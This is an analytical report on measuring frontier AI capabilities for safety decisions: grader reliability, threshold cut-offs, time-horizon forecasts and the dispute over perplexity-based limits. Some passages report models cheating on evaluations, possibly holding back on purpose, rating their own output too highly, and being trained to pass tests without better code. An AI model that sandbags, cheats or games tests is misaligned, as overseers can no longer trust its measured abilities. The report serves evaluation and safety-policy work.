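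The automated grader's agreement with experts is five points lower than the experts' agreement with each other, so it would need about 1.7 times as many comparisons to detect the same difference between two models. This estimate assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that judges make mistakes independently. An expert who is right with probability a then agrees with another expert with probability a² + (1 − a)², so 71% agreement means that a is about 82%. The grader's 66% agreement with such experts implies that it is right about 75% of the time. Random mistakes shrink the measured difference between the models, and the grader's more frequent mistakes shrink it more. If an automated comparison costs a few dollars and an expert comparison takes an hour of a lawyer's paid time, the grader is still much cheaper, even with the extra comparisons.

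This calculation covers only random mistakes. The same notes report that the grader followed the experts less closely when it judged the output of capable OpenAI models, which are related to it. More comparisons don't remove such a bias. Epoch AI's November tests also found that models rated their own output above better human work. Agreement with the experts was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so an automated grader that did well on last year's models may be much less reliable on this year's.

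Simple grading methods may help. RAND, an American research institute, compared ways of grading text with language models and found that a single rubric worked better than more complicated procedures. In several cases it matched or beat human graders who weren't experts. However, none of the text came from agents doing long tasks, and matching non-experts would not be enough for grading an architect's drawings.

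Evaluators can combine automated tests with human review. METR's maintainers almost never wanted a patch that had failed the tests, so it makes sense to run the tests on everything and have people review a sample of the passes. Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 problems, and maintainers would merge 50 of 100 passing patches drawn at random. The estimated share of usable work is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the maintainers had ignored the test results and reviewed a random sample from all 500 patches, they would have needed about 200 reviews for the same precision. Running the tests first therefore cuts the number of expensive human reviews roughly in half, even though the 60% pass rate is twice the estimated share of usable work.

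Evaluators can't assume that the merge rate among one model's passing patches will hold for the next model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests almost equally often but differed in code quality, so applying a rate measured on Sonnet's patches would probably have made GPT-5 look better than it was. Developers also train their models to pass tests, which can raise the test score without making the code easier to maintain. An automated score is a good substitute for human judgement only if evaluators keep checking it against new human judgements, with a fresh sample for each model.

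## Which metric to use when a decision needs a cut-off

Some decisions about AI have only two possible outcomes, such as whether to release a model or hold it back. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set requirements for different levels of capability, such as stricter security once a model could help people without expert training make a biological weapon. A developer that uses a graded score still has to decide which score marks that level, but it applies the cut-off when making the final decision instead of when scoring each run.

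Epoch AI's table of record-setting models on its capabilities index gives an interval for nearly every score. Suppose a rule applied to any model above 156 points. Three readings of the rule would first catch three different models:

| The rule applies when | First model caught | Estimate | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| the upper end of the interval is above 156 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 (up to 157.2) | December 2025 |
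| the estimate is above 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7) | February 2026 |
| the lower end of the interval is above 156 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 (from 156.1) | March 2026 |

GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex are about one point apart and their intervals mostly overlap, but the middle reading puts them on opposite sides of the cut-off. If missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one, the first reading makes more sense. Here, using it would have meant losing less than two months.

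The graded score is still better than a single decisive pass/fail test because it shows how far a model is from the cut-off. Duties can then increase in steps, with more frequent tests as the model gets closer to the cut-off.

### From a score to a judgement

Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress shows how much further analysis a score can need before it supports a decision. Anthropic measures progress with AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it introduced this method in the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. The slope of the index over time gives a rate of progress, which can be compared with an earlier rate.

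METR found that the rate of progress doubled in the year to October 2026 compared with the year before, but the threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Suppose the index rose by 8 points in the first year and 16 in the second. Progress doubled, but if the index had sustained a rise of 10 points a year before AI contributed much, the ratio relevant to the threshold would be 1.6.

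A ratio of 2 wouldn't settle the matter either, since the company might have bought more chips or hired more people, and the threshold concerns only the part that AI contributed. No benchmark measures that part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The decision is therefore less mechanical than the numerical threshold makes it look.

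A developer can also act without deciding that a model has reached a capability level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that could substantially help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability for every earlier model and concluded that it could no longer do so, although it hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had the capability.

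### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

Ruling out a capability usually takes a different test from showing that it is present. Suppose evaluators worry that an agent could break into a well-defended company network. In an easy test, the agent has to break into a practice machine with one known flaw. An agent that fails this after a serious effort almost certainly can't break into the real network, but one that passes might still be far from able to. A hard test uses a realistic copy of the whole network. Passing it is strong evidence of the ability, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more attempts.

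Evaluators rule out a dangerous capability by showing that agents fail at easier tasks. Once agents pass nearly all of these tasks, the test gives a lower bound on their ability but no upper bound. METR reached this point in 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even METR's expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. An Anthropic text reposted by 53AI quotes METR's later finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

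That result is enough to show that the model is above an 8-hour cut-off, but not whether it is above a 40-hour one, because a true horizon of 17 hours would fit the result as well as one of 100. METR's November update added longer tasks, which helps until models pass those too. An index like Anthropic's makes the problem easy to notice because it puts models and benchmarks on one scale, where readers can see which benchmarks have fallen below a model's level.

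A low score also rules nothing out if the agent wasn't trying. METR warns that capable models may hold back in evaluations. When it assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it therefore measured a time horizon and also used AI to review the model's reasoning. METR found many cases of cheating, and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. The judgement that GPT-5 was below a dangerous level rested on these checks as well as on the score.

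None of this matters much when the goal is to show that an agent has a capability, since an agent can't pass a sound test by holding back. Cheating is the bigger concern there, because an agent that cheats can pass without having the capability.

### How far an error moves the date

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs to know when a model will reach a line as well as whether one has. If the time horizon is H today and doubles every d months, it reaches a line L after

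$$t = d \,\log_2\frac{L}{H}$$

months. If the measured horizon is wrong by a factor f, the predicted date is wrong by d × log₂ f.

Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler estimates that every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow. That factor is 1.2 doublings (log₂ 2.3), so it moves the date by 3.6 × 1.2, or 4.3 months, in either direction. With a doubling time of seven months, the same error would move the date by more than eight months. Faster progress makes a given error smaller in calendar time but also leaves less time to prepare.

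Suppose a developer measures a horizon of 20 hours, the line is at 50 hours, and the safeguards take three months to build:

| True horizon today | Time until it reaches 50 hours |
|---|---|
| 8.7 hours (measured 2.3 times too high) | 9.1 months |
| 20 hours (measured correctly) | 4.8 months |
| 46 hours (measured 2.3 times too low) | about 2 weeks |

Someone who reads only the score sees a model at less than half the limit and may do nothing. The trend shows that work on the safeguards has to start within two months. The interval shows that the model could reach the limit in two weeks, so a cautious developer should have started that work more than two months ago.

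A safety margin turns this into a rule the developer can follow in advance. To allow for measurement error, the safeguards have to be ready when the measured horizon reaches 50/2.3, or about 22 hours. The horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 during the three months of building, so work has to start at a measured 12 hours. The drawback is that the safeguards will be ready more than four months before anyone needs them if the measurements were right, and nearly nine months early if the horizon was overestimated.

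The trend is the more reliable part of this forecast. An error of 10% in the doubling time, more than ErnestScribbler found in any version of the analysis, would shift the middle date by about two weeks. More runs wouldn't reduce the factor-of-2.3 error in the horizons, because it comes from the human timings and affects every model alike. A cut-off set at a multiple of an earlier model's horizon, such as four times that of Claude Opus 4.6, would avoid most of this error, since both horizons would be wrong by the same factor. But the cut-off would no longer correspond to a known amount of human work, which was the reason for using hours.

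The forecast also assumes that tasks get harder for agents at a steady rate as they get longer. If difficulty barely rose between 20 and 50 hours, as Nguyen and Fithian found over another range of task lengths, the date would come earlier, and nobody would know until there were enough tasks of that length.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no tasks at all. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss from the dispute over emergence:

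$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token $x_i$ after reading the ones before it. Lower is better. The measurement uses the base model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and use tools.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki wants developers to compare perplexities and base shared safety standards on them. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

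OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models on a fixed sample of its internal code (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% at 0.69.

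In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found a sharp break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

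However, the new rate comes from less than a year of data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts it at four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how one fits the trend. If the earlier rate was 0.022, the score would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about four to ten months, so the date is still uncertain even though the score is smooth and precise.

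People also disagree about what caused the break. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. On this view, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up and needn't continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact. OpenAI has changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and its test sample is small. Newer models were also trained more on code, but this may matter little. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that perplexities on code, web text and other data were strongly correlated across open-weight models.

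Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a break at the same time. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers offer the tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, developers can change it without changing what a model can do, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

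The data support the first objection well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these losses alongside AECI scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 22 points apart on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

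Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though Techkoll reports that METR finds this less clear than in OpenAI's data, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling steadily. Each company tests on its own code, so one can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. A common cut-off would need a common test set, which the companies would have to keep out of their training data.

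Developers normally want a benchmark score to look good, but under a limit on perplexity they would want the loss to look bad. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which can still be extremely capable even though its perplexity is infinite, because it gives some real text a probability of zero. An inspector would spot that trick, though probably not every subtler one. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say that a limit on computing power should still slow progress when companies rearrange their work to avoid it. This requirement applies equally well to a limit on perplexity.

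Ivanov estimated how fast progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. A linear regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). A limit would therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress. By Epoch AI's rough conversion of 5 points to one doubling of the time horizon, horizons would still grow about 2.6-fold a year under the limit.

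The developers of these models were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, companies would put that effort into reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less than half. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. A policy that slowed progress by a third could still be worthwhile, and Ivanov doesn't treat the result as a case against the proposal.

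Perplexity is useful for setting limits because it has no floor or practical ceiling, so it doesn't run out as METR's tasks did. It also costs little compared with paying specialists to attempt 32-hour tasks, and a developer can measure it during training, before anyone has built an agent. But nobody knows in advance what a given value means. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. OpenAI could connect 0.76 with breakthroughs in mathematics only after they had happened, and 0.69 is a guess about the next group of breakthroughs. A limit at 0.69 would therefore be easier to test than one at "can break into this kind of network", but harder to justify.

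Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. A rule that applied when either the loss fell below 0.89 or the index rose above 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3. Combining measures this way also produces more false alarms. If three independent measures each gave a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one of them would do so 14% of the time.

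False alarms are much more tolerable if crossing a threshold triggers more testing rather than an immediate halt. For example, if a new base model's loss fell below an agreed level, the company could be required to run its most expensive tests for dangerous abilities before training the model further. The loss would only need to give a rough warning, and the tests that follow can measure what reinforcement learning adds.
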